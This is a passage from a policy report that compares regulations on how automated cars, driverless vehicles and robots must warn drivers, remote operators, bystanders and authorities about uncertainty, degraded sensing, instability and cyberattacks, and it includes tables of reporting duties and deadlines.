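Leaving out attacks is harder to justify in the car's data recorder. Regulation 157 requires the recorder to store the reason for each takeover request. The permitted reasons include a planned event, an unplanned event and a system failure, but not an attack. An investigator who read the recorder after a spoofing incident would probably find "system failure", or no entry at all if the car had noticed nothing. Later supplements deal with matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference and haven't changed this, judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list from a service that tracks vehicle rules.

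### The manufacturer has to find the attack

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets security rules for nearly all road vehicles with electronic controls. It requires manufacturers to build vehicles that can detect and prevent attacks, to monitor the vehicles after sale, and to keep data investigators can use to analyse attacks.

An annex lists the threats that manufacturers must consider, including counterfeit satellite signals. The listed remedy requires the vehicle to check whether the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. This is difficult for a satellite receiver because most civilian signals carry no signature. If a listed remedy isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. For manipulated sensor data, the suggested remedy is to compare different sources, which is the principle behind the residual test.

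When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must reduce it "within a reasonable timeframe". It must also report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year, or more often "if relevant". If the authority finds the response inadequate, it may withdraw the manufacturer's security certificate, which the manufacturer needs to get new models approved.

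Regulation 155 does not require anyone to tell the driver, the passengers or the owner about an attack. The reasons against an instant alarm don't apply to a letter sent three weeks later, after the manufacturer's analysts have confirmed what happened. An owner who never hears of a confirmed attack may keep using automation that someone has already deceived once. A duty to send the owner such a letter would be a small burden, and the regulation could have included it without requiring any change to the dashboard.

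### A regulation for driverless vehicles that isn't yet in force

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also describes the rules as approved, but they cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends.

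The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It has fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157. According to the officials who drafted it, in a session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a written argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in service. Manufacturers can therefore choose warnings that suit their vehicles, but outsiders may not be able to tell from the regulation how many seconds of warning a passenger or remote operator will get, as they can with Regulation 157.

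Manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Officials are still working out which security incidents these reports should include. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any identified threat to a safety-relevant control unit, even if the unit had not been compromised. The authority would then learn of attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

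The summaries of the regulation mention no duty to tell occupants about a suspected attack, but a summary of a long legal text could easily omit one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance has a part on how the system and its users interact, but guidance can't create obligations. Until the regulation takes effect, the EU can approve fully automated vehicles under its own law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

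### Level 3 cars on sale

Regulation 157 covers takeover requests in more detail than any other rule, but hardly anyone can buy a car that has to follow it. BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered the two Level 3 systems that European buyers could order, and the updated 7 Series and S-Class don't include them. In autumn 2026, private buyers in Europe and the United States seem to have no new Level 3 car to choose from, unless a dealer has an older one in stock. Cars already sold keep their Level 3 systems.

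Honda released the first Level 3 car in 2021, offering about 100 for lease in Japan. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, for particular roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Fleet companies ran them at first, rather than private owners. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* shows whether a model counts as self-driving in Britain.

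Most people with advanced automation have a Level 2 car, for which the ten seconds don't apply.

### Robots and the people around them

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers robot arms, warehouse robots and most other machines, but not approved road vehicles. Three of its requirements directly concern warnings.

An autonomous mobile machine must send its supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of what it is doing. The information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention. This is the clearest duty in these laws to warn a remote operator. "Impending" means that the alert should come before the harm, but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds before, and it doesn't require the machine to report the uncertainty in its perception.

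If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light. This rule is in the 2006 directive, so it already binds manufacturers. The signal must be unambiguous and easy to perceive. It needn't identify the fault, but a clear warning is probably more important to someone standing beside a faulty robot.

Under the regulation, designers should also make machines with some autonomy communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand, where relevant. It lists words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as possible means. A robot arm that strains at a heavy cup would fit this description. But the duty concerns planned actions, and a robot can announce its plan clearly while being wrong about where the cup is.

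The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could lead to danger. The machine must also collect evidence of interference with its safety-relevant software, but it doesn't have to show that evidence to people nearby.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to such a duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited weaknesses. They must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. The act covers many robots but exempts type-approved road vehicles, so the owner of a hacked warehouse robot has a right to be told about the hack, while the owner of a hacked car does not. Even so, users hear from the manufacturer after the incident rather than from the robot while it is happening.

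ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The standard is voluntary, though manufacturers often use such standards to show that they comply with the law. It deals much more with stopping robots safely than with making them report the reasons for their behaviour. For a dangerous fault, it usually calls for a protective stop, and the risk assessment determines how quickly and within what distance the robot must stop. The new edition also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety, mainly through protection against unauthorised access.

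Cutting power to stop a robot isn't safe if the robot needs power to stay upright. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, on legs or on wheels. The project began in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years, so buyers of humanoid robots are unlikely to have it soon. Until ISO publishes it, no dedicated international standard specifies how such a robot should warn people that it is close to falling, or how early.

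### Which machines the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. People who oversee such a system must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and to stop the system. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make it err. The act sets no deadline for alerting the overseer.

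A robot can be high-risk because of what it does. The act's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people from a distance by their faces, as a patrol robot might. A robot can also be high-risk through product law, which in the 2024 text covers machinery if learned software performs a safety function and an outside body has to assess it. That would include a neural network that stops an arm when a person comes close, but not one that only chooses which parcel to pick up. The 2026 amendment seems to have removed machinery from this second route and left its AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, so robot makers need to read the two laws together.

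The EU AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law, but the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Drones covered by EU aviation safety law get similar treatment.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

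### Reports that come afterwards

In the United States, the main federal reporting requirement is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency last loosened in June 2025. It applies if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. Manufacturers and operators must report to the agency, not to people at the scene.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, Level 2 and above | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
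| US crash-reporting order, Level 3 and above | A lesser crash with property damage of probably more than $1,000 | Monthly |
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of security monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe security incident or an actively exploited weakness | First warning within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

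The American order no longer requires a report when a crash involving a Level 2 car only leaves a vehicle in need of a tow. It also doesn't cover failures that don't cause a crash. If counterfeit signals make a car cross a lane line and an alert driver steers it back, no report is required, although the incident would be more informative than many minor collisions. Nor is a report required when a takeover request comes too late but no harm results.

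### Where a duty exists

The table combines the rules for vehicles and robots. "Partly" means a duty covers only some machines or cases. The entries for remote operators come from the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act because the UN regulation for driverless vehicles isn't in force.

| Condition | Driver of a Level 3 car | Remote operator | Bystander | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
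| Uncertainty | Partly: a takeover request if the car can't continue, but no graded display | Partly: from 2027, if a mobile machine needs its supervisor to intervene | No | No |
| Degraded sensing | Partly: a takeover request if the system can no longer meet the rules, otherwise the car may just slow down | Partly: as above | Partly: hazard lights when a car brings itself to a stop, sound or light from an unsupervised machine with a dangerous fault | Only after a reportable crash |
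| Instability | Yes: an immediate takeover request once the car detects the failure | Partly: as above | Partly: as above, with no dedicated standard yet for balancing robots | Only after a reportable crash |
| Attack | No duty to name it, but a takeover request if the car detects that it can't drive properly | Partly: the manufacturer must inform affected users of a robot afterwards | No duty to name it | Yes: yearly for vehicles, within 24 hours for severe incidents with many robots |
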